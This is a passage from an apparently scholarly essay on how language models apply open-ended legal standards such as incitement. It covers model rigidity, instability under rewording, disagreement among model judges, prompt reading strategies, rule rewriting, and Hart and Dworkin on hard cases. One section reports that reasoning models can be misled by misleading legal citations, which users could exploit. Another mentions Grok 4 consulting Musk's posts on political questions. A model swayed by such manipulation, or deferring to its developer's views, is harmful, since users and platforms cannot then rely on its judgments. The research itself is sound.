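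The people balanced law against justice, but the models did not. Models told to follow the law largely ignored justice in both their decisions and their reasoning, and models told to decide by justice disregarded the legal rules. The models seem to have decided by whichever one the prompt named, so "formalist" does not quite describe them.

Asking the models to consider sympathy for the parties made them somewhat less rigid, as did asking them to predict a judge's decision instead of making their own, but they were still far more rigid than the people. Providing precedents had little effect, which is surprising given how strongly precedent affected GPT-4o in the war-crimes appeal. The precedent there may have helped answer an open legal question, whereas precedent adds little when a model is already following a clear rule.

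It is hard to say which side did better. Katz and Zamir designed their method for questions with no demonstrably correct answer, and how to balance law and justice is such a question even when the rule is clear. *JusticeAxis* (2026), a benchmark for legal judgment, treats both extremes as failures, as its subtitle, "Between Rigid Rule Application and Ungrounded Discretion", indicates. It reports that small and large models fail in different ways, so they may need different corrections.

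Incitement law includes much of the weighing in the test itself, so it doesn't set justice against the rule in quite this way. A judge who considers the speaker's standing and local tensions under the Rabat factors is following the law. A model told to follow the law might do the same, or it might apply something closer to a fixed rule, such as whether the post contains a command. Katz and Zamir's results don't show which it would do, but they suggest that a platform should be careful about asking whether a post is "unlawful" in one prompt and "unacceptable" in another. A model might answer the two questions quite differently, even though human moderators might blend them.

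These findings also seem to conflict with von Cossel's, in which six models flagged many lawful insults under section 130(1). If models told to follow the law ignore everything else, a post's offensiveness should not have affected their answers. Safety training could explain the difference. Gnadt and colleagues suspect that it makes models oversensitive to offensive language, but it gives them no comparable reason to favour a sympathetic war-crimes defendant. A model can ignore some irrelevant facts but not others, so a high score on a car-accident case is weak evidence of how well it would handle hate speech.

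### Agreement among models

Katz and Zamir also found that the models' decisions varied far less than people's. Consistency is generally good in a judge, but consistent decision-makers can still all make the same mistake.

*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) compared how three models and three human annotators graded machine-written legal reasoning about European Court of Human Rights cases. The models agreed with one another more than the humans did on how comprehensive the reasoning was (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.41 versus 0.09). Yet each model's scores correlated only weakly with the human consensus (0.16 to 0.33). The study concludes that the models were following a pattern they shared with one another. That may be so, but the human annotators agreed so little that their consensus is a weak standard for judging the models.

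Three lawyers might disagree over the post about the hostel on Mill Road while three models all gave the same verdict. A platform that took the models' agreement as a sign of a clear case would remove or keep the post without noticing that it was borderline.

### What ordinary people find reasonable

Some legal standards depend on what ordinary people think. A driver is negligent, for instance, if a reasonable person would have taken more care. In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) tested whether models could reproduce such judgments by giving them three experiments previously run on lay people. The latest version of the paper includes nearly 10,000 simulated decisions.

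The negligence experiment, originally by the law professor Christopher Jaeger, described accidents that someone could have prevented with a precaution, and varied how many people usually take the precaution and whether it was worth its cost. In Arbel's version, seven models judged the same accidents, with and without instructions to play an invented person of a certain age, income and political outlook. The models made each judgment in a new session, so they could not adjust one answer to fit another. The table shows how far each change moved the average score on a 21-point negligence scale when the models played a person.

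| Change to the story | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of people take the precaution, instead of 10% | 4.98 | 9.71 |
| The precaution is worth its cost, instead of too costly | 1.11 | 4.41 |

Both people and models gave more weight to what others usually do than to cost, and six of the seven models did so individually. This departs from textbook law. Justice Holmes wrote in 1903 that usual practice may be evidence of what people ought to do, but that reasonable prudence sets the standard. Arbel takes the result as a sign that the models learned how people judge carelessness rather than just reciting doctrine. The same result would count against the models if they were measured against textbook law.

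The models exaggerated the effects of both common practice and cost, roughly doubling one and quadrupling the other, although the cost effect in people was too small to be statistically significant. An earlier version of the study, with a different set of models, found that the models understated the effect of common practice, with an average shift of 2.6 points, about half the human figure. Arbel therefore trusts the models more on which facts matter to people than on how much they matter. But a verdict requires a cut-off, so a model that ranks the facts correctly can still find negligence where most people would not.

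In the second experiment, on consent, a customer who wanted reward points bought an item he intended to give away. People thought a lie about the points would matter more to him than a lie about what the item was, but that the lie about the points undermined his consent less. In the third, a company promised no fee but included one in the small print. People thought courts would probably enforce the fee even though it was unfair. Arbel reports in the 2026 version that the models reproduced both patterns. In the earlier version, most of the nine models tested on the consent case did not reproduce the whole pattern.

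These reasonableness questions lie in the penumbra, where the average lay answer is only one possible standard. That answer could still be useful for incitement, because several tests depend on how listeners understood the words. A platform could ask a model how ordinary residents would read the remark about their grandfathers. But a court deciding an incitement case usually needs to know how one particular audience understood the words. Arbel notes that models favour majority views and become less reliable as the simulated group gets narrower. To interpret "go to work" on Rwandan radio, a model would have needed to simulate the station's audience rather than ordinary listeners elsewhere.

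### Filling a gap with a known answer

Judgments in the penumbra are hard to test because nobody has the correct answers. Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, avoided this problem by hiding a term from a real contract, describing an event that would trigger it, and asking readers to predict what the term said. The predictions could then be compared with what the parties had actually agreed.

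Lay people predicted the hidden contract term correctly about half the time, twice as often as chance. Experienced lawyers were right 59% of the time and models 88%. The models' predictions changed when Arbel and Hoffman rewrote other terms and became less accurate when the researchers withheld the contract, so the models were not just recalling standard contracts. Still, about two-thirds of their success came from general expectations about such deals. They were nearly perfect when the hidden term was commercially normal but only about 60% accurate when the parties had chosen something unusual, which was still better than any of the human groups.

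This is probably the best evidence for using models where the legal text doesn't settle the case. A case that looks open may contain more clues than a human reader notices, and some apparent disagreement between lawyers may arise because they miss those clues. But the drop on unusual terms matters for incitement, because veiled calls to violence succeed by looking like ordinary remarks.

The comparison is also limited because the parties to those contracts had settled the hidden term before anyone tried to predict it, whereas nobody has settled whether the hostel post is incitement. A prediction of what a court would say is not itself a ruling. Researchers could make a closer comparison by asking models and lawyers to predict the hidden outcomes of incitement appeals decided after the models were trained.

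### Strictness in an incitement case

An older objection to machine judges was that they could not recognise a relevant feature in a case unlike any they had seen. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) tested models on judging whether people had broken rules, and concluded that the models seemed to have some real understanding of the concepts. If that is right, the argument over machine judges depends more on whether strict application of rules is desirable. Kieffaber (2025) argues in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Public Policy* that textualists, who decide cases by the words of a law and value predictability, can't reject an AI judge without contradicting themselves.

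This argument has some force for core cases of incitement. A model applies *Brandenburg* faithfully when it clears the council candidate's "one day" speech for lack of imminence and doesn't let the word "vermin" affect its decision.

In other cases, a strict reading could narrow the standard. A model might rule out incitement in the hostel post because it contains no explicit call to action, although American courts also recognise implicit encouragement. It might similarly treat "don't hurt 'em" or "peacefully and patriotically" as decisive. Some judges have done so, so the result would not always be wrong, but the model would have reached it without weighing the rest of the evidence.

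Applying a standard strictly can also broaden it. For example, a model that took Charles Evers's warning about broken necks literally would flag a speech that the Supreme Court protected.

Coan and Surden (2024) argue in *AI and Constitutional Interpretation* that language models can't remove the need for human judgment from constitutional law. Their point also applies to incitement. Someone has to decide whether the prompt mentions implicit encouragement, which rulings it includes, and how much of the speaker's history the model sees. A strict model will follow those choices closely, so the person who writes the prompt may have more influence over the result than a legislator would expect.

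Facts about a speaker are the hardest to handle strictly because some are relevant to incitement and others are not. In the war-crimes appeal, the defendant's personal qualities had no legal relevance, so GPT-4o was right to ignore them. In an incitement case, a speaker's earlier threats can be evidence of intent, and a following among armed men makes violence more likely, but kindness to neighbours should not excuse a call to burn down a hostel. Changing these facts one at a time would show whether only the relevant ones affect a model's verdict.

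## Whether the same case gets the same answer, and whether reading instructions help

The verdict on whether a post is incitement should stay the same if a platform runs the same prompt twice, asks whether the post is lawful instead of unlawful, or switches to another company's model. If one of these changes alters the verdict, the outcome depends on something unrelated to the post or the law. The changes are worth testing separately, because a model that gives the same verdict a hundred times on one prompt may still reverse it when someone rephrases the question.

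### Judge Newsom's chatbots

American judges often ask how ordinary English speakers would understand a word in a statute or contract. In 2024, Judge Kevin Newsom of the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit put that question to chatbots in two cases.

The first concerned James Snell, a landscaper who had installed a ground-level trampoline. Branch's opinion for the court in *James Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company* (2024) recounts that his insurer refused to defend him when an injury on the trampoline led to a lawsuit. The insurer said the job was not "landscaping". According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Newsom spent "hours and hours (and hours)" on that question before telling a clerk, on a whim, to ask a popular language model what the word ordinarily means. The answer was more sensible than he had expected, but it did not affect the result, because the court could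 reject Snell's claim without deciding what landscaping is.

The second case, *United States v. Deleon*, concerned the sentence for an armed robbery. Federal guidelines recommend a longer sentence if the robber "physically restrained" someone, and the question was whether threatening a person with a gun counts. Newsom asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini ten times each for the ordinary meaning of the phrase. The think tank AEI reports that he found slight differences between the answers but also "a common core". The Decoder's *Ordinary chatbot answers could be an asset in court, judge suggests* reports that the answers consistently described tangible force applied through direct contact or a device. Newsom compared the differences to those you would find in a survey of millions of Americans.

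Running one chatbot ten times is more like asking one person ten times than asking ten people. People differ because they have heard and used a phrase in different settings, whereas the chatbot's answers differ mostly because the software picks words partly at random.

The thirty answers also did not match the governing law. The court's precedent treated holding people at gunpoint as physical restraint, and Judge Rosenbaum (2024) explained for the court that it had to follow that precedent even if the judges disagreed with it. Newsom knew this and was asking only about ordinary meaning. But a platform could run the same check on "incitement" and get thirty matching answers that do not reflect the *Brandenburg* test.

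Newsom trusted the chatbots mainly because developers train them on a "mind-bogglingly enormous amount of raw data", from novels to comment threads, so they should be able to predict how ordinary people use words. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, doubt this. They think a chatbot asked for a definition probably imitates what people have written about words in dictionaries and language forums, rather than surveying how people use them.

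### Running the same prompt again

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word, and the software usually picks among the likely ones at random. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 60% and "no" 40% when asked whether the post about the hostel on Mill Road is incitement. Two runs would contradict each other 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). The software can largely prevent this by always choosing the most probable word. The model would then answer "yes" almost every time, but a moderator would no longer see that "no" had a probability of 40%.

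Models that reason before answering have more chances to give different answers to the same question, because a small difference early in the reasoning can change the conclusion. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme gave commercial reasoning models summaries of legal cases and asked which party should win. Purushothama and colleagues describe the answers as significantly unstable, even with the same model and the same prompt.

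Two users who posted the same sentence on a platform could get different verdicts. The difference would be accidental, but it would be as hard to justify to the user who lost as the arbitrary enforcement that worries American courts.

### Rewording the question

Purushothama and colleagues tested whether wording affects models' answers, using 138 short scenarios about insurance claims, adapted from real policies. In one, a car accident damages a satellite navigation device, and the question is whether it counts as an "accessory". More than 1,300 people had already judged the scenarios for an earlier study by Waldon and colleagues, about 30 per scenario. Purushothama and colleagues put every scenario to 15 models in nine forms that asked for the same information. The models were GPT-4, the much older GPT-2, and 13 open models with up to 70 billion parameters.

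The table shows how often a model's verdict under each form went against the majority of its nine verdicts on the same scenario.

| Question | Share of verdicts against the model's own majority |
|---|---|
| Is John covered, yes or no? | 9% |
| Is John covered, no or yes? | 13% |
| Is John not covered? | 24% |
| Do you agree that John is covered? | 24% |
| Do you agree that John is not covered? | 50% |
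| Do you disagree that John is covered? | 61% |
| Do you disagree that John is not covered? | 44% |
| A. John is covered. B. John is not covered. | 39% |
| A. John is not covered. B. John is covered. | 24% |

There were 2,070 combinations of a model and a scenario, and in only nine did all nine forms produce the same verdict.

That result makes the models look worse than they should, because some of the questions are confusing. Purushothama and colleagues acknowledge that people also find it hard to say whether they disagree that someone is not covered. The people in the earlier study answered only a plain question, so we don't know how consistent they would have been across all nine forms. GPT-4 was also far more consistent than most of the other models, giving the same verdict on at least seven of the nine forms for 125 of the 138 scenarios. But even when Purushothama and colleagues excluded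 the four most troublesome forms, the verdicts were unanimous only a third of the time.

Some models' verdicts barely depended on the scenario. Three models gave the same verdict on all 138 scenarios when asked the plain yes-or-no question, and three more did so on at least 127. Such a model would score perfectly on a test that repeats the same question, but rewording the question exposes the problem. "Yes" means "covered" in some forms of the question and "not covered" in others, so a model that always answered "yes" (or "A") would split its verdicts 5–4 on every scenario. The smallest instruction-tuned Llama model split 5–4 on 129 of the 138.

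Choi took five contract disputes from earlier work by Arbel and Hoffman and had Claude 3.5 write 2,000 paraphrases of each. The answers varied considerably with the phrasing, the model and the method used to extract an answer from its output. Purushothama and colleagues point out that some of the paraphrases changed the wording substantially, so a few of the changed answers may have been reasonable. Waldon and colleagues found that they could easily get the opposite answer by editing Newsom's two queries.

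These results are most worrying for courts, where a party could try many wordings and submit only the answer it liked. Platform users can't do this, because a platform normally applies one prompt to everyone. But whoever writes that prompt may be setting the scope of the rule without realising it. If a model flags twice as many posts when asked "Is this post incitement?" as when asked "Do you agree that this post is incitement?", choosing between the two questions is a policy decision, even though they mean the same thing.

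### How close the models came to ordinary readers

Purushothama and colleagues also compared the models' answers with the share of people who thought each claim was covered. GPT-4 came closest. With the plain question and the best possible cut-off, its probabilities predicted the majority view in 83% of the scenarios, compared with 61% for always predicting "covered".

One of GPT-4's mistakes involved an artist who fills an upstairs bathtub with paint to dip sculptures in. The tub cracks and the paint ruins her walls. Her policy covers damage from a sudden flow of water from an "internal source", and the prompt asked how ordinary speakers would understand that phrase. GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage, but only 17% of people did. The rest had probably noticed that paint is not water. A bathtub is a plausible internal source, so GPT-4 may have focused on the phrase that the question emphasised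 and neglected the requirement that the liquid be water.

Eric Martínez's *Traditional and Computational Canons* reports very similar numbers but draws a more hopeful conclusion. In disputes over ordinary meaning from real American cases, GPT-4 agreed with the lay majority 78% of the time, or 83% where that majority was clear. Models were about as good at predicting how people would read a text as the judges who had decided the cases with dictionaries and the traditional canons of interpretation.

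Purushothama and colleagues reply that judges should hesitate to rely on a system that is wrong a fifth of the time and can't reliably indicate when. That is sensible advice, but if judges do no better, the error rate is not a reason to prefer dictionaries. The instability is a more serious objection, because a model that agrees with most people on a question may not agree with them when the question is reworded.

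### Newer models

Most of the models in that experiment were old. Purushothama and colleagues wanted to test Newsom's argument about training data, so they chose models with little training beyond reading text and following instructions. They also summarise a follow-up by Petersen and colleagues, which tested GPT-5 on similar scenarios. With its reasoning switched on, GPT-5 was relatively robust to rewording, but its answers still did not correlate well with people's. Newer models therefore seem less sensitive to wording, but they may still not read policies as ordinary people do.

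Arbel and Hoffman also found more stability than the earlier studies did. In their test with hidden contract terms, differently trained models kept giving the same answer, even with different prompts. The models may have agreed because the rest of the contract contained clues, and a two-sentence post contains far fewer.

More reasoning can also make a model worse at applying an open-textured term. *When Reasoning Becomes Overthinking* tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on whether clauses in German employment contracts were lawful. As reasoning effort increased, accuracy fell and the models interpreted ambiguous legal terms too broadly. If the same thing happened with incitement, a platform that paid for longer reasoning might end up applying a broader standard.

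Reasoning models may also be easier to mislead with legal citations. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) added misleading material to legal questions and measured how well models resisted being misled. On one index, where higher is better, the older Llama 3.1 scored 78.2% and OpenAI's reasoning model gpt-oss-120b scored 43.1%. The study suggests that training a model to reason at length may make it better at rationalising whatever it reads. A user appealing the removal of a post, or reporting a lawful one, could exploit this by citing an irrelevant judgment.

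*Too Fast, Too Shallow* (2026) tested 19 models on constitutional reasoning and found a related weakness. Across 196,000 evaluations, the models were right less than 70% of the time. Logically irrelevant features heavily influenced their answers, and several reasoning models did worse than medium-sized models without reasoning.

The scores companies publish for their newest models usually measure accuracy, which reveals little about stability. On Vals AI's *LegalBench* (2026), a collection of legal reasoning tasks, Claude Fable 5 led in October with 88.56%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 88.51%. These scores are almost identical, but the two models could disagree on nearly 23% of the test if they made their mistakes on different questions.

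### Measuring disagreement between models

Changing the model can affect the results far more than changing the wording of the instructions. With von Cossel's element tree, GPT-5 mini missed most of the illegal posts that Mistral Large caught, although both received the same questions and notes. A platform that switched between them would be enforcing a very different rule.

He and colleagues measured this kind of disagreement for rules that developers use to train models. They rephrased 56 principles from Anthropic's 2023 constitution for Claude as requirements, such as "Your response must not be threatening or aggressive." The cases came from WildChat, a collection of a million real conversations with chatbots. Five open models served as judges: two versions of Alibaba's Qwen, two of Google's Gemma, and Llama 3.3. Each received a user's message and the chatbot's reply, then gave a verdict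 on whether the reply complied with the rule. The judges always gave their most probable answer, so random sampling did not cause the differences between them.

The measure of disagreement is Shannon entropy:

D = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y)

Here y is a possible verdict, P(y) is the share of judges who reached it, and the sum covers every possible verdict. With logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits. If three judges say a reply complies and two say it doesn't, the calculation is:

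D = −(0.6 × log₂ 0.6) − (0.4 × log₂ 0.4) = 0.442 + 0.529 = 0.97

| Split among five judges | D |
|---|---|
| 5–0 | 0 |
| 4–1 | 0.72 |
| 3–2 | 0.97 |

For yes-or-no verdicts, the maximum D is 1 bit, which requires an even split and so can't occur with five judges. A single dissenter already raises D to 0.72, whether the other four judges approve the reply or condemn it. D therefore measures how divided the judges are, but not which side is right.

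He et al. tested all 56 rules on 1,000 conversations. For 20 of the rules, at least one judge disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations.

The judges disagreed most about a rule that required a reply to "clearly recognize a right to universal equality, recognition, fair treatment, and protection against discrimination". They were unanimous in only 6% of conversations, and the average entropy was 0.81, which implies that they split 3–2 in roughly half of the conversations and 4–1 in most of the rest. This may be because ordinary conversations rarely concern equality. The rule doesn't make clear whether a reply that never mentions equality, such as a pasta recipe, breaks the rule or is outside its scope.

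Agreement can be just as uninformative. The judges may agree about a ban on threats mainly because chatbots seldom threaten anyone, and such easy cases wouldn't show how the judges would handle a veiled threat.

### Which way models lean without instructions

Textualist judges keep to a law's words, while purposivist judges ask what the law was trying to achieve. He and colleagues call these approaches "narrow" and "broad". They had each model judge the conversations under a narrow instruction, under a broad one, and with no instruction about how to read the rule. For conversations where the narrow and broad readings produced opposite verdicts, they checked which of the two the uninstructed verdict matched.

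All five models leaned towards the broad reading on average, though how strongly depended on the model and the rule. They mostly chose the broad reading for rules about minimising existential risks to humanity and supporting "life, liberty, and personal security". Most models leaned the other way on rules about avoiding toxicity, racism and sexism, and about not offending non-Western cultural traditions.

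A broad reading doesn't always catch more cases, so this leaning differs from silent broadening. Read literally, a rule that every reply must "minimize existential risks for humanity" might prohibit the pasta recipe, which does nothing about existential risk. A reader who considered the rule's purpose would allow it. Considering the purpose of a ban on incitement would more often widen the ban, since the law exists to prevent violence and a hint can cause violence just as a command can.

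The rule on toxicity and racism, one of the closest to a ban on hate speech, was among the exceptions. Von Cossel's models flagged lawful insults far too often under section 130(1). The two studies used different models and very different texts, so their results don't contradict each other, but they are a reason not to assume that a model will lean the same way on different rules.

### Naming a way of reading

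The first fix He and colleagues tested was adding an interpretive strategy, a stated way of reading the rule, to the prompt. They wrote twelve, drawing on *Reading Law* by Justice Antonin Scalia and Bryan Garner. One was narrow, one was broad, and the other ten were more specific and based on traditional canons. The choice of strategy could easily determine the answer for the hostel post ("Our grandfathers would have known what to do").

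| Strategy | Instruction to the model | Probable effect on the hostel post |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Keep to the plain meaning of the words | Lawful, because the post contains no call to act |
| Broad | Serve the purpose of the rule | Incitement, if the model sees a risk of violence |
| Omitted case | Don't stretch the rule to situations it doesn't address | Lawful, if the policy doesn't mention hints |
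| Negative implication | Treat a list as complete | Lawful, if the policy lists only commands and threats |
| General terms | Give general words their full breadth | Incitement, if the policy bans "encouraging" violence |

He and colleagues tried the strategies on 5,000 conversations, using the five rules that had divided the judges most. The table shows the average entropy with no strategy and the lowest and highest results among the twelve.

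| What the reply must do | No strategy | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.55 (negative implication) | 0.79 (narrow) |
| Indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 (surplus meaning) | 0.71 (three strategies) |
| Show flexibility and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.43 (negative implication) | 0.67 (omitted case) |
| Minimise assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 (broad, harmonisation) | 0.55 (negative implication) |
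| Show caution and conservative judgment | 0.56 | 0.42 (harmonisation) | 0.57 (consistent usage) |

("Surplus meaning" tells the model to give every word some effect, "harmonisation" to make the parts of a rule compatible, and "consistent usage" to give a repeated word the same meaning throughout.)

The best strategy for each rule reduced disagreement by a quarter to a third. That is a worthwhile gain from adding a sentence or two to the prompt, but the judges still disagreed about many conversations. No strategy was best for every rule. Negative implication helped most with the rule on equality and least with the rule on assumptions about the user.

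A strategy can also create disagreement where there was none. He and colleagues took the average reduction in entropy in conversations where the judges had disagreed and subtracted the average increase where they had agreed. For the rule about humanity's benefit, only the surplus meaning strategy scored above zero. They tested only the five most divisive rules, so there was a lot of disagreement to remove. On a rule that models already apply alike, the same instructions might create more disagreement than they remove.

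Choosing a reading strategy because it makes models agree would also be strange, like a court adopting textualism to reduce dissents. Each legal system already has some rules for reading alleged incitement. American courts recognise implicit encouragement, so the narrow strategy would be wrong for the hostel post even if it made every model agree. German judges must rule out plausible lawful readings of ambiguous words before convicting, so a broad strategy could be wrong in Germany.

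Telling a model how to reason may also improve its explanations more than its verdicts. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* tested GPT-5.4 on European freedom-of-expression cases, with and without expert-written instructions. The instructions made its reasoning more comprehensive but its predictions no more accurate. GPT-5.4 went through the European court's four-step test in about 90–100% of cases even when the prompt didn't describe the test. Its accuracy mostly reflected the more common outcome in the data, so following the right steps had not led it to apply the test well.

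### Rewriting the rule

The second repair was to revise the rule until different ways of reading it led to the same verdict. This time He and colleagues had a single judge, Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion parameters, apply each rule under all twelve strategies. They used the entropy formula to measure how much the twelve verdicts on each conversation differed. A smaller Qwen model wrote the revisions.

He and colleagues tried two methods. In the simpler one, the smaller model saw three difficult conversations and proposed ten new versions of the rule. The version with the lowest entropy became the starting point for the next round, and the process stopped when further rounds brought little improvement. The other method used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Agreement between the twelve readings made up 80% of the reward, and similarity to the original text,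 measured letter by letter, made up the other 20%.

The table shows the average entropy on 5,000 new conversations for the original rules and for the best revisions that most human reviewers thought had kept the meaning.

| Original requirement | Revised requirement | Entropy before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Not promote or condone them | 0.265 → 0.027 |
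| Respect everyone's privacy, reputation and property | Not infringe upon them | 0.345 → 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Not contain content that violates them | 0.317 → 0.051 |
| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 → 0.033 |
| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.337 → 0.016 |

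These reductions are much larger than the ones from naming a strategy, but they measure how much one model's verdicts vary across twelve instructions, whereas the strategy figures measure disagreement among five models. The five models disagreed more about the rule on equality than about any other, yet Qwen 2.5's verdicts on that rule varied the least of all 56 when the strategy changed. Qwen, Llama and Gemma might therefore still disagree about a rewritten rule, even if Qwen gives the same verdict on it every time.

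Three of the revisions also turned a duty into a ban. For example, a neutral description of a torture method in answer to a history question arguably fails to "discourage and oppose" torture, but it doesn't "promote or condone" it. The revised rule therefore allows replies that the original may have forbidden. It is probably a better rule for a chatbot, since few people want a condemnation of slavery in an answer about something else. But part of the gain in consistency may have come from requiring less of the chatbot.

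He and colleagues had seven people check whether the revisions substantially changed the rules' meaning. The revised torture rule averaged 0.43 on a scale from −1 (a significant change) to 1 (mostly the same meaning). When several rules were trained on together, all the reviewers accepted the resulting revisions of the two rules about humanity.

The simpler method did much worse, and only one of its five revisions satisfied a majority. It fitted one rule to a few example conversations, turning "minimize long-term risks for humanity" into a requirement that every reply include "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme". The revised rule probably scored well because even readers with opposite theories of interpretation can usually agree on whether a reply contains a song.

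The reward for staying close to the original text offers only limited protection against this, because deleting "not" from a rule reverses its meaning but changes only three letters, while a faithful paraphrase may change nearly every word. The human check was therefore essential, and He and colleagues conclude that people should review the rules at the end of the process.

A developer can rewrite its own constitution and a platform its own policy, but with *Brandenburg* or section 130(1) they can change only the explanation in the prompt. If a platform replaced "do not incite violence" with "do not use a command that names a violent act", models would probably agree much more often. But they would miss the hostel post, whatever the resident meant by it, and flag a teenager who tells a friend complaining about the rent to "go rob a bank, then". If the platform still reported these removals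 as "incitement", it would have narrowed the standard to exclude posts like the first and broadened it to include remarks like the second.

### Agreement on the wrong scope

Entropy can be zero even when every verdict is wrong. If five models all behaved like Model B in the first section's example, they would wrongly flag the same 75 lawful posts, yet the entropy would be 0 for every post. Adding more models of the same kind would not reveal the errors.

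*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) found that real models share leanings. It compared 26 models with people on 25 questions about what is reasonable. The models' answers were generally in line with people's but more like one another, and they appeared to favour governments and corporations more than people did. On a question about detaining immigrants, a randomly chosen model gave a higher answer than a randomly chosen person 94% of the time. Differences that large occurred on only four questions, but smaller shifts in a consistent direction occurred on 15 more.

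Consistency is more reassuring when someone can check the answers. GPT-5's uniform results on the choice-of-law problem were impressive because they were also correct. But when models agree about a borderline post, it can be harder to notice that their choice is contested.

Disagreement is a more useful signal. If five models split 3–2 on the hostel post, or one model changes its verdict when a moderator rewords the question, the platform has a good reason to send the post to a person. Some of these referrals will be unnecessary, because the disagreement may come from a confusing prompt or a model's bias toward answering "yes". Posts on which the models agree still need spot checks, because reviewers would otherwise never see errors the models share.

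A platform could run a similar check before adopting a reading instruction or a rewritten rule. Lawyers would first label a set of posts, including coded threats, quotations and lawful insults, under the original standard. The platform would then calculate precision and recall against those labels with the old prompt and the new one. If entropy falls while precision and recall hold steady, the new wording has probably made the models more consistent without changing what the rule covers. If recall drops sharply, the models may be agreeing only because the new wording no longer covers the difficult cases.

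## Who settles the cases the standard leaves open

When models disagree about the hostel post, sending it to a person makes sense only if that person has a better claim than the models to decide it. Whether a judge has that claim depends partly on what judges do in the penumbra, which the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Ronald Dworkin disagreed about for decades.

### Hart and Dworkin on hard cases

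Hart thought that when neither the settled meaning of a rule nor earlier decisions resolve a case, no answer is legally correct yet, and the judge has discretion to choose one. In a postscript to *The Concept of Law*, published after his death, he added that the choice must not be arbitrary. The judge needs general reasons, as a conscientious legislator would, but is still making a little new law. Judges may do this because the legal system gives them the power.

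Dworkin replied that judges don't act as if there is no law left to apply. One of his main examples was the 1889 New York case *Riggs v. Palmer*. Elmer Palmer had poisoned his grandfather, whose will left him most of the estate, and the statute on wills had no provision about murderers. The court refused to let him inherit, relying on the principle that nobody should profit from their own wrong. Dworkin argued that such principles are part of the law and still guide judges when the rules don't settle a case.

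In *Law's Empire* (1986), Dworkin argued that a judge should look for interpretations that fit past laws and decisions well enough, then choose the one that shows them in the best moral light. He imagined Hercules, a judge with unlimited time and ability, doing this for the whole legal system. Dworkin thought that even hard cases nearly always have a right answer, although competent lawyers may never agree on it.

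Suppose the post about the hostel on Mill Road reached an American court and the precedents on implicit encouragement didn't settle it. Hart's judge would have to make a choice, while Dworkin's judge, Hercules, would ask why American law protects so much advocacy of lawbreaking. Perhaps listeners should be free to judge an argument for themselves, so the state may intervene only when a speaker leaves them no time to think. Or perhaps speakers should not answer for violence they did not intend. Both explanations fit *Hess* reasonably well. The first tends to protect a hint that readers have to think about, while the second gives more weight to the resident's intentions. Hercules would have to decide which explanation fits the other cases better and which is more just.

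If Hart is right, a model that gives a verdict on the post under *Brandenburg* is making a small piece of law, and nobody with the power to authorise that has done so. A platform has more freedom with its own policy, because it could openly delegate the choice to the model. If Dworkin is right, the model may be able to find the correct answer, but it has to construct the best justification of the law as a whole, which is different from predicting how most annotators would vote. A prompt with a statute and six examples gives it little material for that.

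Even on Dworkin's view, people need to know whose attempt at the right answer counts. A court's decision binds the parties even if the court is wrong and the model is right. Both theories therefore leave the final decision to a court. A judge who follows Hart could treat the model's answer as a suggestion about what the law should become, while a judge who follows Dworkin could treat it as an argument about what the law already is.

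### What ambiguity collapse loses

Gur-Arieh and colleagues leave that dispute aside, noting that even most textualists accept that legal materials don't settle every case. They focus on what people lose through ambiguity collapse, when a model picks one of several legitimate readings by itself. Three of the losses they describe matter most for incitement.

A model's yes-or-no answer doesn't show whether a case was borderline. If the model answers "yes" for the hostel post, the platform records the same label as it would for a post telling a crowd to burn the building down. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a similar problem with an automated assistant from the U.S. tax authority, which asks questions such as whether an expense was "necessary". A taxpayer who relies on the result may learn later that courts disagree about such expenses.

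The model's answer can also contain a hidden value judgment. An employer who asks which applicant is most "qualified" might care about productivity, leadership or getting on with colleagues. A model that only names an applicant has ranked these qualities, but the employer may take the answer as a fact about the applicants.

When an AI model applies a legal term such as "incitement", authority over what the term means shifts to the companies that build and deploy the model. In an extreme example, reporters found that xAI's Grok 4 sometimes searched for Elon Musk's posts before answering divisive political questions.

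Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that models often have to pick one reading to be useful, and object only when doing so causes harms like these. They reject He and colleagues' view that disagreement between models is inconsistency to reduce. When models disagree about whether a reply serves humanity's benefit, Gur-Arieh and colleagues think the question is a moral one on which reasonable people also differ. They think it might be more troubling if the models all agreed, because nobody would notice that the models had chosen one reading over others.

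This is convincing for a rule about humanity's benefit, but a split caused by a confusing question doesn't reflect a reasonable difference of opinion.

Courts and moderators must reach a verdict even when a case is close. A post is either up or down, and leaving it up while people deliberate is itself a decision. But they can reach a verdict and still disclose that the case was close. Courts publish dissents alongside binding judgments. They also have default rules for doubtful cases, such as the German requirement to rule out plausible lawful readings before convicting. A platform could announce that doubtful posts stay up, or that they come down for a few hours during a riot. It would still get an immediate verdict, and users would know who had chosen the default.

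### Why a persuasive opinion proves little

A model told to reason like Hercules could probably write a convincing judgment on the hostel post. The central argument of Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein's *Generative Misinterpretation* is that such a text would not show that the model had reached the result by reasoning. Readers normally take a well-argued opinion as evidence that the judge worked through the law, much as teachers took a good essay as evidence that a student understood the course. These inferences were reasonable while such texts were hard to produce any other way. At least two of the three authors have now replaced take-home exams with supervised ones.

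Grimmelmann and colleagues argue that adjudication requires a good-faith and at least minimally rational effort to reach a legal conclusion. They reject the view that a persuasive opinion deserves authority however it was produced. If a judge let a pet octopus choose the winner by picking between two boxes of food, a flawless written opinion wouldn't make the decision legitimate.

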